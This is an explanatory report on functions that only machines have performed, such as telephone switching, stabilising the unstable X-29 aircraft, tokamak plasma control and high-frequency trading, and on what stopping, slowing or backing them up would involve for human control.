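# Functions That People Never Performed and What Taking Back Control of Them Would Mean

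## What it means for a function to have no manual mode

Most automation gives a machine a job that people already knew how to do. Clerks kept ledgers before software did, and pilots held airliners on course before autopilots did. If the machine fails, people can in principle take the job back, because a manual method exists and they can learn it. Other jobs have never been done by people, so there is no earlier practice to return to when the machine fails. Nobody has ever traded shares in microseconds by hand, or manually corrected a national power grid within a second of a disturbance.

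A *machine-only function* is a job that only machines have ever performed at its present speed or volume. Some writers call it "AI-native", but *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) ties that term to who holds the authority to revise a system, which has little to do with whether people ever did the system's job. The term is also misleading because many of these machines run on ordinary software whose rules people wrote. Only some are *learned systems*, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

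A *human-performed version* of a function is an earlier practice in which people did the same job to a usable standard. A *manual mode* is an arrangement, available now, in which people take over the machine's actions and keep the function running. A function may have had a human-performed version but have no manual mode today. Whether a manual mode could work depends heavily on the *available time*, the interval between a disturbance and the point when nobody can prevent the resulting harm. The available time matters less if the system has a *safe state*, a condition in which people can leave it without active control and it causes no serious harm. A parked car is in a safe state, unlike an aircraft in flight.

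Where no manual mode exists, people still have six ways of regaining control:

- *Stopping* halts the function, by a kill switch, a disconnection or a trading halt like the one during the flash crash of May 2010.
- *Slowing* changes the function's rules so that it runs at a pace people can follow.
- *Reducing* cuts its scope or volume until people or simple tools can handle the rest.
- *Substituting* hands it to a simpler or earlier automatic system.
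- *Limiting in advance* fixes by human decision, before operation, what the machine may do and what triggers a response.
- *Doing without* ends the function, and people live under the arrangements that preceded it or under new ones that do not need it.

Which of these options are available, and what their drawbacks are, varies considerably between machines. We can compare them by asking whether people ever did the job, what stops them from doing it now, what happened when the machine failed or somebody stopped it, and what regaining control involved.

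### Too fast, too large, or never practised

People may be unable to perform a function because it is too fast for them, meaning that they need more time to perceive, decide and act than is available. Physiology limits how short that time can be. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) defines simple reaction time as the minimum a person needs to respond to a stimulus. Francis Galton measured it in the nineteenth century and got less than 190 milliseconds for young subjects responding to a visual signal. Recent large studies report slower responses, partly because the computers used for timing add delays. *Differential Functional Changes in Visual Performance during Acute Exposure to Microgravity Analogue* gives a range of 200 to 600 milliseconds for reported averages and treats anything under 100 as physiologically unreasonable.

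Seeing the signal takes up part of that time. *Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action* reports recordings of brain activity in subjects who pressed a key in response to an arrow. The brain's visual response came at about 110 milliseconds and the keypress at about 265. The subjects sat ready, expecting a signal and knowing what to do about it, which is seldom true of people facing a real fault.

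Suppose a fault does irreversible damage 100 milliseconds after it begins (the figures in this example and the next two are assumptions, except for the reaction times). A person who reacts in 265 milliseconds, without stopping to think, is 165 milliseconds too late. If she also needs two seconds to work out what the fault is, she is more than two seconds too late. Adding a thousand people would not help, because they can't divide a reaction among themselves, and even the quickest of them would be too late.

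A job may instead be too large for people to do. The number of people who must be working at any moment is the number of decisions per hour, times the minutes each decision takes, divided by sixty. Suppose a filter checks 100 million messages an hour, and a person would need half a minute for each. That makes 50 million minutes of work every hour, or about 833,000 people working at once. Because a week has 168 hours and a working week perhaps 40, the employer would need some 3.5 million staff. A person could check any one of the messages, but no employer could find or pay enough people to check them all. This calculation assumes that the decisions are independent, so people can make them at the same time. If each decision has to wait for the result of the last, extra staff sit idle and the problem is speed.

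A function can also lack a manual mode because nobody has practised it, even though people are well able to do it. For example, a program might have scheduled the valves of a city heating network since the network opened. It makes 40 decisions an hour, a person could make each one in six minutes, and an hour's delay does no harm. Four people on duty could run the network, which would require a staff of about 17. But nobody has written the procedures or trained for the job, and training takes nine months. If the program fails for two weeks in January, the network has no manual mode, although it could have one by the following winter.

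Only speed is a limit in principle, however many people are available. People could handle the volume if the work were cut enough, and they could gain the practice they lack with money and time. Even speed is a limit only at the function's current pace. People can slow trading by rewriting an exchange's rules, but no rule change can slow the pitching of an unstable aircraft, because physics sets its pace.

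### The telephone exchange

Telephone switching fits neither side of the opening contrast comfortably. People did it, for decades and well, and they could not do it now.

In a manual exchange, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, traced how AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, replaced these operators with electromechanical switches. Pulses from the caller's dial moved a series of selectors until they completed a circuit, and no part of the switch learned anything. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the first such switch in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and completed the conversion on Santa Catalina Island, off California, in June 1978.

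Growth was the main pressure. Among *n* subscribers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers make more than a billion. In a big city an operator had more exchange names to learn and more switchboard positions to reach, and more of her calls had to pass through intermediate boards. AT&T's need for operators therefore grew faster than its network. By 1930 the industry employed nearly 190,000 operators, the great majority of them young women. Orbach warned that year that, at the current rate of growth, the company would need most of the young women in American cities within a few years. The warning deserves some suspicion because it assumes that growth would continue at the same rate. AT&T had also limited its pool of candidates by hiring only women who met very specific criteria, though Feigenbaum and Gross think it would have had the same trouble with a larger pool.

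Their figures allow a rough estimate of how many operators a return to manual switching would require. At peak times an "A" operator, who answered the caller, handled 200 to 300 calls an hour, and a "B" operator, who rang the destination, handled 800 to 1,000. If a national network had 100 million calls in its busiest hour, each passing through one operator of each kind, it would need 400,000 "A" operators at 250 calls an hour and about 111,000 "B" operators at 900, all working at once. That is more than two and a half times the whole operating workforce of 1930, and it doesn't allow for shifts or for the slower work of a larger network.

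Call switching affected nearly everything else AT&T did, so the company had to rework the rest of its business before dialling was any use. It issued new handsets, numbers and directories, rewired its exchanges, and found other ways to time calls, write bills and deal with emergencies. Callers were used to asking for an exchange by name and then giving four digits, so engineers put letters on the dial to let them spell the start of the name.

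The changeover also reduced the trained staff. In the smaller cities that Feigenbaum and Gross examined, the number of operators fell by nearly half, and those who stayed handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. A companion paper, *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that women who were operators when the machines arrived were more likely, a decade later, to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work.

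A function that people once performed well can still lose its manual mode. Telephone switching became too large to do by hand, though it was never too fast for people, and it then fell out of practice as the switchboards and the women who knew how to use them disappeared. Small places kept manual switching longest because a small exchange was easy for an operator to handle and automating it saved little.

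### Watching a machine that decides faster

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, explains why people who cannot do a job also tend to fail at supervising the machine that does it.

Bainbridge argued that an operator who monitors a computer's decisions "has been given an impossible task". A company installs the computer because it makes decisions faster than an operator, takes more factors into account and applies more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge at a more general level whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company chose the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is hard to see why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

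Even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, so an automatic alarm has to monitor it, and somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Operators also need time to learn what the process is doing before they take over. People who ran plants by hand came into the control room a quarter or half an hour early to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over at once acts on very little information, with skills that have faded from disuse.

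Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills. Her argument is even stronger for a machine-only function, because no generation of operators ever performed it manually.

She wrote that if people must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate that people can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she thought the plant should shut itself down. For failures that run their course within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response at whatever expense. If nobody could supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. For failures that take a little longer to unfold, she thought drilled responses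 could buy time.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener approached the same difficulty by considering interruption. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they make. But he argued that if they understand it only after it has finished its task, their ability to criticise it is useless.

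Slow reactions are only part of the problem, because people also need feedback to see what an action has done and correct it. Wiener compared the supervisor of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. The supervisor may have a working off switch within reach and not learn until too late that it was time to use it. In another of Wiener's examples, a factory turns out bottles at maximum productivity until the owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock, having found out that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nothing in that factory happens in milliseconds. The owner is ruined because he learns of the harm after it is done, which can happen at any speed.

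Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program was among Wiener's examples, answered him in *Science* that September. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he argued that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and carries out only the intentions its programmer specified or others that follow from those. That is a fair reply to talk of machines taking over, but it doesn't solve the problem of timing, since a machine that does exactly what somebody specified can still do it faster than anybody can reconsider.

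Wiener's remedy was to have people decide earlier. If they start something too fast and irrevocable to interrupt, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they want. This report calls that limiting in advance, and a good deal of computing already works this way. *On the theory of system administration* (Burgess, 2000) describes an arrangement in which people set a policy for a network of computers and revise it over weeks or months, while automatic repair deals with whatever happens in between. Burgess likened the repair software to an immune system, which is faster than any doctor as long as its program is adequate, and the administrator to the doctor who helps when it is not. His formal result concerns the average condition of a system whose disturbances come and go, so it does not cover the case that worried Wiener, in which a single disturbance does permanent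 harm.

### Override and fallback

People who interrupt a machine in time have overridden it, but its work may still go undone. *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails*, a column in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, distinguishes override, a person's ability to stop or overrule the machine, from fallback, the organisation's ability to perform its essential mission afterwards.

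An escalator offers both an override and a fallback. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, treats the red button beside it as the simplest form of stop, since the hazard is visible, anyone may press the button and pressing it is generally safe. People can still use the halted escalator as a staircase. A pilot who switched off the computer that steadies an unstable aircraft would have an override but no fallback. Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system should be able to halt "in a safe state", which is sensible, but Perez observes that the requirement rarely comes with enough detail to settle what counts as a safe state. A state that is safe for the machine may also be intolerable for the people who were relying on it.

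Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, sorts a company's dependencies on AI by what would happen if the AI went away. A dependency is substitutable if another model or supplier could step in, degradable if the service could fall back on staff or simple rules, and irreducible if losing the AI means losing the service. A dependency can change class over time. Shelby describes a firm that replaces its rule-based software for monitoring payments with a learned model. The firm can return to the old rules while they are still maintained, but once it scraps them the dependency becomes irreducible, even if no person ever did the monitoring.

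Human fallbacks decay in the same way. Shelby counts one as real only if the people are on the payroll, can still do the work without the AI, and rehearse it often enough. Otherwise he calls the fallback "fictional", even if the company lists it in its risk register. His examples are invented, and the test relies on judgement rather than measurement, but it is strict. A machine-only function with a paragraph about "manual procedures" in its emergency plan would fail the first condition, because nobody is employed to do the work.

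An override is also weaker without a fallback. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off, yet find it increasingly hard to do so because it has nothing to put in the system's place. Independent backup systems, retained expertise and tested changeover procedures make it easier to switch the system off.

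The backup can be the system itself rather than a person. Under the industry's scale of driving automation, a level 3 car drives itself but needs a human to take over when it can't handle a situation, while a level 4 car must get itself to safety within the conditions it was designed for. According to *Defining AI-Native Systems*, handing control back to a person proved so awkward that level 4 became the more tractable target. If a sudden handover works badly in driving, which hundreds of millions of people practise daily, it is not a promising plan for jobs that nobody has ever practised.

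### Functions that nobody used to need

These concerns may seem excessive, since the world managed without these services until recently. Stock exchanges, for example, worked before anyone traded in microseconds. On this view, a machine-only function needs no manual mode, because if it fails, people can go back to living without it.

Sometimes a function can be withdrawn without anyone needing a manual version of it. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Three days later, as Perez recounts, the American government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone until the end of the month. Nobody needed a manual version of Fable 5, because the public had had it for only three days and, Anthropic said, other available models could do comparable things.

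As people build on a function, how recently they lived without it becomes a poor guide to whether they could do so again. In 1940, Americans over thirty could remember life without dial telephones, but about 60 per cent of AT&T's telephone service was on dial. Wherever the machines had gone in, the company had reworked its numbers, bills, buildings and workforce around dialling. A better guide is whether the older arrangements still exist, with staff and equipment, and could carry today's load.

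Whether people can do without an automated function also depends on who they are and when they have to choose. An air force can decline to buy an aircraft that only a computer can keep steady, and it will lose only some performance. Once such an aircraft is in the air, its crew cannot do without the computer for even a few seconds.

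## Unstable aircraft and fusion plasmas

The Grumman X-29 was an aircraft that only computers could keep steady. Grumman built two for NASA, the US Air Force and DARPA, the American military research agency, and the first flew in December 1984. The X-29 had forward-swept wings and a pair of smaller surfaces, called canards, ahead of them.

An aircraft is stable in pitch if its lift acts behind its centre of gravity, because lift increases as the nose rises and the extra lift then pushes the nose back down. If the lift acts ahead of the centre of gravity, the extra lift pushes the nose further up, which produces still more lift. *Respect the Unstable* (2003), by Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, which supplied the X-29's control hardware and software, explains why designers might want an unstable aircraft. A stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down to balance the lift, which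 wastes some of the lift and adds the tail's weight. These penalties shrink as the aircraft becomes less stable.

Grumman's designers wanted only mild instability, for flight near and above the speed of sound. But the point where lift acts moves sharply backward when an aircraft goes supersonic, so an aircraft that is slightly unstable at supersonic speeds is highly unstable at subsonic speeds.

People have flown unstable aircraft by hand, including the Wright brothers' aircraft, which Stein mentions, but nobody has hand-flown one that diverged as fast as the X-29. Its pilot used the stick to tell the computers how he wanted the aircraft to move. The computers, which ran ordinary software, worked out how to move the control surfaces and sent up to 40 commands a second, according to NASA. The throttle was the only control the pilot could work mechanically.

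### Calculating the human limit

A small disturbance in an unstable system grows as e^(pt), where *t* is time and *p* is the growth rate. The disturbance doubles every 0.693/*p* seconds. Stein puts the X-29's worst growth rate at 6 per second, so an error in the nose's position doubled about every 0.12 seconds.

Suppose a pilot corrects an error *x* in proportion to its size, but her correction takes effect *d* seconds after she sees the error. In the simplest model, the error changes at the rate

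dx/dt = p·x(t) − k·x(t − d)

where *k* is the strength of her correction. She needs *k* to be greater than *p*, or the correction will be too weak to overcome the growth. But she can't make *k* as large as she likes, because she is always responding to an old error. If she pushes too hard, she will still be pushing after the error has gone, and the nose will swing further each time.

To find the upper limit on *k*, we look for the strength at which the swings neither grow nor die away. If we put a steady oscillation of ω radians per second into the equation, its real and imaginary parts give

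k·cos(ωd) = p and k·sin(ωd) = ω

Dividing the second by the first gives tan(ωd) = ω/p. With θ = ωd, this becomes tan(θ)/θ = 1/(pd). For any angle between 0 and 90 degrees, tan(θ)/θ is greater than 1, so there is a solution only if pd is less than 1. The upper limit is kd = θ/sin(θ), which falls from about 1.57 to 1 as pd rises from 0 to 1. The lower limit, kd = pd, rises from 0 to 1 over the same range, so the two limits meet when pd reaches 1, and beyond that point no strength of correction works.

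Assuming a delay of 0.2 seconds, the X-29's product is 6 × 0.2 = 1.2, which is over the limit. By the time the pilot's correction takes effect, the error is 3.3 times as large as the one she saw. To stay under the limit, she would need a delay of less than 167 milliseconds, but the people who pressed a key in response to an arrow took about 265. The computers issued a new command every 25 milliseconds, and if that were the only delay, their product would be 0.15. The real delay was longer because the sensors, filters and hydraulics also took time.

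If the correction also depends on how fast the error is changing, the limit on *pd* in this model rises from 1 to 2. In theory, a controller with a perfect model of the aircraft could stabilise it with any delay, by using its own recent commands to predict where the nose is now. But the effect of a gust still grows 3.3-fold during the delay, before any controller can counter it, and so does any error in the prediction. With a delay of one second the factor would be about 400, which would overwhelm any real aircraft.

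*Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025), a NASA re-analysis that uses detailed models of the X-29, gives a measured example of the gain. One model represents the backup controller at Mach 0.7. Engineers had added a circuit to this controller that responds to the rate of change and so partly anticipates the motion. The circuit raised the extra lag that the system could tolerate from about 25 degrees to 39. At the frequencies concerned, this increased the spare delay from roughly 58 milliseconds to 75, so anticipation helped, but only by about 17 milliseconds.

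### Balancing sticks

*A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research* (Jex, McDonnell and Phatak, 1966) describes an experiment that measures the human limit. An operator steadies a first-order system, like the one in the equation above, while it becomes more and more unstable, until she loses control. The growth rate at which she loses control was found to depend mainly on her effective time delay, which combines seeing, deciding and moving. Under the simple formula, an operator who loses control at 5 per second has an effective delay of 200 milliseconds, and one who lasts until 7 per second has a delay of 143 milliseconds. The X-29's growth rate of 6 per second lies between these. Even an operator who could just manage that rate would have no attention left to steer a course, which is presumably why researchers also used the task to study workload.

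Stein makes the same point with a stick balanced on the hand. If all the weight is at the top, the stick's growth rate is the square root of *g*/*L*, where *g* is gravitational acceleration and *L* is the stick's length. A long stick falls slowly, so it is easy to balance. Flying the X-29 by hand would be like balancing a one-foot stick, and Stein didn't think anyone could expect a pilot to do that, "at least for very long".

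Stein's explanation relies on a result of the engineer Hendrik Bode. The *sensitivity* of a control system at a given frequency is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance, so feedback shrinks the disturbance when the sensitivity is below 1 and magnifies it when the sensitivity is above 1. Bode showed that the logarithm of the sensitivity, added up over all frequencies, has a fixed total whatever controller the designer chooses. Stein compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never get rid of it. For a stable system the total is zero, so every improvement at one frequency brings an equal deterioration at others. For a system with one unstable growth rate *p*, the total is π*p*, so the deterioration always exceeds the improvement.

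Any real controller works reliably only up to some frequency Ω, so the total has to fit below it. Spreading it evenly gives the lowest possible peak sensitivity, e^(πp/Ω). Stein takes Ω for a person to be 10 to 15 radians per second. With *p* at 6, the peak is then between 3.5 and 6.6, and a discrepancy of 15 to 28 per cent in how the system responds could be enough to make it unstable. For the X-29's automatic controls, Stein uses 40 radians per second and gets a peak of about 1.75.

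Even that fell short of the usual military requirements, and the X-29 flew only because the project got special relief from them. Several design teams argued for years about who was making a mistake before agreeing that no controller could do much better. A rule of thumb in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 27* (2012) suggests that a human pilot would react too slowly to stabilize the aircraft. A control loop with a delay of 0.2 seconds can act effectively only up to about 5 radians per second, and more realistically 3, while the X-29 diverged at 6.

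Grauer found that Stein's figure of 40 was about right. Stein attributed it to airframe bending and the computers' sampling rate, but in the detailed models it seems to come from the hydraulic actuators and the control law together. The aircraft also appears somewhat less robust in these models than Stein thought, with a peak sensitivity as high as 2.7. Grauer concludes that the method is useful for understanding the limits but too imprecise for design.

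A product below 1 doesn't guarantee that a pilot can fly the aircraft by hand. The X-59, NASA's quiet supersonic research aircraft, has a worst growth rate of about 3.1 per second. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, its product is 0.62, well within the simple limit, but the aircraft still needs a flight control system to stabilise it and make it handle acceptably. A pilot also has to navigate, land and cope with gusts.

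### More computers as the fallback

Stein says that if an aircraft like this loses its controller, "you eject or you die". A person couldn't take over, so the backup had to be another machine.

*Operational Viewpoint of the X-29A Digital Flight Control System* (Chacon and McBride, 1988) describes three digital computers that worked in step. In each cycle, every computer chose among the sensor readings, calculated its commands, exchanged them with the other two and checked that all three sets were identical. A separate circuit then selected the middle of the three signals for each control surface, so that a single wildly wrong value could not reach the hydraulics.

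Three channels are enough to survive one failure, because the two working ones can outvote the bad one. In general, surviving *f* failures by majority vote takes 2*f* + 1 channels. According to Stein, even the best electronic equipment fails about once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours. If each channel fails once every 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, the chance that two of the three fail in the same hour is about 3 in 100 million.

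The weak point is the assumption that the computers fail independently. Three computers running the same program will produce the same wrong output at the same moment if the program has an error. For this reason the X-29 also carried three analogue channels, with simpler control laws built into electronic circuits. Chacon and McBride write that this backup could recover the aircraft from anywhere in its flight envelope, the range of speeds and heights at which it was allowed to fly.

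The backup lost little robustness by being simple. In Grauer's models of the aircraft at Mach 0.9, it had a better (lower) peak sensitivity than the main digital system, 2.0 against 2.7. But it could tolerate less weakening of its corrections, and it lacked many of the main system's features. It used only pitch rate as feedback, whereas the digital system also measured acceleration and could adjust the flaps for efficiency.

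NASA had tried the combination earlier on an F-8C, which *An overview of NASA's digital fly-by-wire technology development program* describes as the first aeroplane to fly with digital fly-by-wire as its primary control and no mechanical backup. Its single-channel digital system used hardware from the Apollo programme. *Mechanization of and Experience with a Triplex Fly-by-Wire Backup Control System*, by Lock, Petersen and Whitman, reports that the analogue backup gave satisfactory handling in the conditions that six pilots tried over 42 flights.

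If all the X-29's flight controls had failed, the pilot would have had very little time to eject. At a growth rate of 6 per second, a nose that is 0.1 degrees off reaches 10 degrees in about 0.8 seconds, though the simple model is unreliable at large angles. The X-29 programme completed 374 test flights without incident, so it never tested whether a pilot could eject in time.

An Airbus A320 also has no mechanical connection between the pilot's main control and the main control surfaces, but its airframe is stable. Stein notes that if its electronic connections fail in cruise, it can keep flying and the crew can bring it down with a weak mechanical trim system. This is a poor manual mode that would be little use just before touchdown, but the unstable X-29 couldn't have had even that.

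A prototype of the Saab Gripen, a Swedish fighter about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed on landing in February 1989 despite having three digital channels and three analogue backups. The pilot survived with minor injuries. The control laws had commanded the control surfaces to move faster than they could, and the aircraft began to oscillate and went out of control. The hardware had not malfunctioned, and comparing the channels with one another would not have revealed the fault because every channel was working as designed. Saab redesigned the control laws, lost a second aircraft to a similar cause in August 1993, and redesigned them again, this time successfully.

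### Deciding when to switch

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed a general form of this kind of backup, called the Simplex architecture. It combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can prove safe with a simple one that performs adequately and that engineers can verify. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the complex one can take the system beyond recovery, so engineers don't have to verify the complex controller, which might be a learned system.

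The X-29's cross-checks detected disagreement between computers. A Simplex monitor also has to track the aircraft itself, because a controller that is working perfectly can still do something disastrous. Software that checks a system in this way while it operates is called a *runtime monitor*.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Stein stresses that no controller can stabilise an unstable system from every starting point, because a controller's corrections have a maximum strength. In the simple model, a correction of at most *U* can overcome the growth only while *px* is less than *U*, so no person or machine can recover from an error larger than *U*/*p*.

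A monitor that waits until the error reaches *U*/*p* will be too late. Suppose it needs τ seconds to detect the problem and switch, and that in the meantime the faulty controller pushes at full strength in the wrong direction. The error then grows both from the instability and from the push. For it to remain recoverable, the monitor must act before the error reaches

(U/p)·(2e^(−pτ) − 1)

With a growth rate of 6 per second and a switching time of 50 milliseconds, the threshold is 48 per cent of the recoverable limit. At 100 milliseconds it is less than 10 per cent, and at about 116 milliseconds, the doubling time, it is zero. A slower monitor can't guarantee a recovery even if the aircraft was perfectly level when the fault began.

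The monitor needs estimates of the aircraft's current state, how fast errors grow in the current conditions, how much force the controls have left, and how long the switch will take. Any of these estimates can be wrong. Growth rates change with speed and height, and ice or damage can change them in ways engineers never modelled. If the monitor relies on the same faulty sensor as the complex controller, both will have the same error. The X-29 had separate gyroscopes for its backup, but the digital system used them if its own failed, which made the two systems less independent. Engineers can allow for these uncertainties by making the monitor switch earlier, but then it will switch more often when nothing is wrong, and the complex controller will be in control less of the time.

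The simple controller must also be able to recover the aircraft, and it moves the same control surfaces through the same hydraulics as the complex one. Once a Gripen was oscillating with its surfaces already moving at full speed, replacing the software would not have made them move any faster.

People can also switch the monitor off. Stein's example is the Chernobyl reactor, which was unstable at low power because more steam in its tubes strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. On the night of the April 1986 accident, the operators twice disabled circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically. When the power began to rise, the control system inserted all the control rods available to it at their maximum rate, which was too slow. Stein estimates that the instability grew at a rate of between 1.5 and 2 per second, about the same as a falling ten-foot stick, which a person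 can balance easily. He thinks an automatic shutdown would have had time to save the plant if the circuits had been working. His account is his own simplification, but it shows that a fairly slow instability can be deadly if the correction is even slower.

### Holding a plasma in place

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its nuclei. Researchers want to fuse the nuclei to produce energy. Like the X-29's designers, they accept an instability in return for better performance. A plasma generally confines heat better when its cross-section is taller than it is wide, but the magnetic fields that stretch it also tend to pull it away from the middle. If the plasma drifts slightly upward, the pull grows stronger and carries it further, until it hits the wall.

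The metal wall of the chamber slows this down, because a moving plasma induces electric currents in the metal that push the plasma back. But the currents fade, often within milliseconds, so an automatic controller has to adjust the magnetic coils before the plasma moves too far. Nobody has ever done this by hand. If we assume a growth rate of 200 per second, the displacement doubles every 3.5 milliseconds, and simple proportional correction works only if the delay is under 5 milliseconds. For a person with a delay of 0.2 seconds, the growth rate multiplied by the delay would be 40, compared with 1.2 for the X-29.

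For decades engineers wrote the controllers as ordinary software, with one set of programs to estimate the plasma's position and shape from magnetic measurements and another to adjust the coils. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave et al., 2022) describes a single neural network that replaced much of this software. The network learned by trial and error in a simulator, then controlled the 19 coils of TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland, 10,000 times a second. It held plasmas in several shapes, and in one experiment it held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

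TCV's conventional controller started each plasma and handed it over to the network at a set time, so the experiment did not test a learned controller from beginning to end. The pulses were also short, on a machine where a failure has relatively minor consequences. The network mainly changed how engineers produce a controller, since they could specify the plasma they wanted and train the network to find the commands. It did not change whether people could take over, because they could not have done the job of the earlier software either.

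The fallback is to end the plasma. Operators prefer to do this gently through a rampdown, which reduces the heating and electric current in stages. The plasma can become unstable during the rampdown too, so a gentle stop needs a working controller until the end. If the controller has failed, or the plasma is already out of control, the result is a *disruption*, in which the plasma abruptly loses its heat and current. A protection system can fire frozen pellets into the plasma to spread its energy more evenly over the walls, which limits the damage but does not save the plasma.

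Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, trained a model to improve the gentle stop. It combined physics with data from 311 earlier pulses, only five of them in the high-performance conditions that matter most for a reactor. They then used reinforcement learning to design rampdowns that would avoid known instabilities even if the model was somewhat wrong. Experiments on TCV showed statistically significant improvements in several measures. The machine still carried out the rampdown, but people could examine the plan beforehand. This form of control, limiting in advance, gives them far more time to think than they would have during the pulse. Whether it would work as well on a much larger machine is uncertain, because only small extrapolations had been demonstrated with the model.

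Engineers are also preparing controllers for tokamaks that have yet to run. In October 2025 Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American fusion company, announced that they would work together on SPARC, a tokamak the company was building in Massachusetts. They planned to run simulations before its first plasma to look for ways of operating it. A new machine has no operating records, so the engineers depend heavily on the simulator being right, and the first real failures may be expensive.

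Stopping a plasma abruptly can do more damage in a larger tokamak. If we double every dimension and keep the plasma's pressure the same, the plasma holds eight times as much heat but the wall has only four times the area, so each square metre of wall must absorb twice as much. A larger current also produces larger forces on the structure when it collapses, and it can accelerate some electrons into a beam that burns into the wall. On a small research tokamak, operators can often accept a disruption and start another pulse the same day. On ITER, the very large international tokamak under construction in France, a single bad disruption could require months of repairs, so operators would have a strong reason not to stop the plasma abruptly unless they had to.

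They could still stop it. Once the plasma is gone, there is nothing left to balance, and engineers can take as long as they need to find the fault. The X-29 had no such safe state between take-off and landing, and ejecting could have saved the pilot but not the aircraft.

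## High-frequency trading

A market maker offers to buy a share at one price, the bid, and to sell it at a slightly higher price, the ask. If she completes both trades, she earns the difference, called the spread. People made markets this way on exchange floors for centuries, which may count against calling high-frequency trading a function that people never performed.

Whether high-frequency trading is a function that people never performed depends on how we describe the job. An investor who wants to sell at once needs somebody willing to buy, and floor traders provided that service, called market making, well enough for stock markets to grow very large. But a floor trader dealt in a few securities at one exchange and changed her prices at most once every few seconds. A high-frequency firm posts and withdraws prices for thousands of securities on many exchanges, often within microseconds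 (millionths of a second), which nobody has ever done by hand.

*Is high-frequency trading inducing changes in market microstructure and dynamics?* (2010) dates the take-off of high-frequency trading to 2005, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, revised its rules for trading across competing exchanges. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) cites a figure that algorithms of all speeds handled 92 per cent of the volume in American shares by 2019. People still enter some orders themselves. The CFTC (2019), which regulates American futures markets, compared two successive two-year periods and found one product, a future on the Nasdaq-100 share index, in which the automated share of trading fell while total volume grew. However, people who trade by hand usually rely on machines to post the prices.

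### How a machine makes a market

The firm's computer receives the orders, trades and cancellations that exchanges publish and keeps its own copy of each order book, the list of offers that nobody has yet accepted. It estimates what a share is worth from the latest prices of that share, related shares and index futures. It places a bid below that estimate and an ask above it, and lowers both if the firm holds too many shares. Before an order leaves, other software checks it against limits that people have set. When the estimate changes, the computer cancels its orders and sends new ones. When somebody trades with it, it updates its record of the firm's holdings and may reduce the firm's risk by trading something related, such as index futures.

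A person could carry out any of these steps with a pencil, given time. Speed matters because a firm can lose money if others trade on its outdated prices. Suppose a share is worth $50.005 and the firm bids $50.00 and asks $50.01, gaining half a cent on each share it trades. News then raises the share's value to $50.06. If a faster trader buys at $50.01 before the firm can cancel its offer, the firm loses five cents a share, which wipes out the gain from ten ordinary trades of the same size.

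Firms and exchanges have therefore spent heavily on tiny gains in speed. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, mention a $300 million transatlantic cable that would save 5 milliseconds, and a Singapore exchange that claimed to respond to an order in under 90 microseconds. Such an exchange could respond to nearly 3,000 orders, one after another, in the time a person needs to react, which is about a quarter of a second.

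A slower market maker can protect herself by setting a wider spread, as floor traders did. Until 1997 the smallest spread for most shares on the New York Stock Exchange was an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Markets could go back to human market makers, but trading would be more expensive and its volume would probably fall a great deal.

### Price jumps too quick to interrupt

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden jumps and crashes. They counted a jump or crash if the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or roughly a dozen every trading day.

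The sizes of the events lasting more than a second followed a power law, in which doubling the size of a price change makes it rarer by the same factor each time. When the researchers included shorter events, the sizes no longer followed this pattern. The published version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), attributes the change to an "all-machine phase" in which people can no longer intervene.

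They attribute this to fast algorithms crowding into the same strategies. In their model, a trader who looks at the last *m* price movements has 2^(m+1) strategies to choose from. Fast algorithms have to be simple, so *m* is small. If *m* is 3, there are 16 strategies, so 100 traders will average about six per strategy and tend to buy or sell together. If *m* is 9, there are 1,024 strategies and most traders will act alone.

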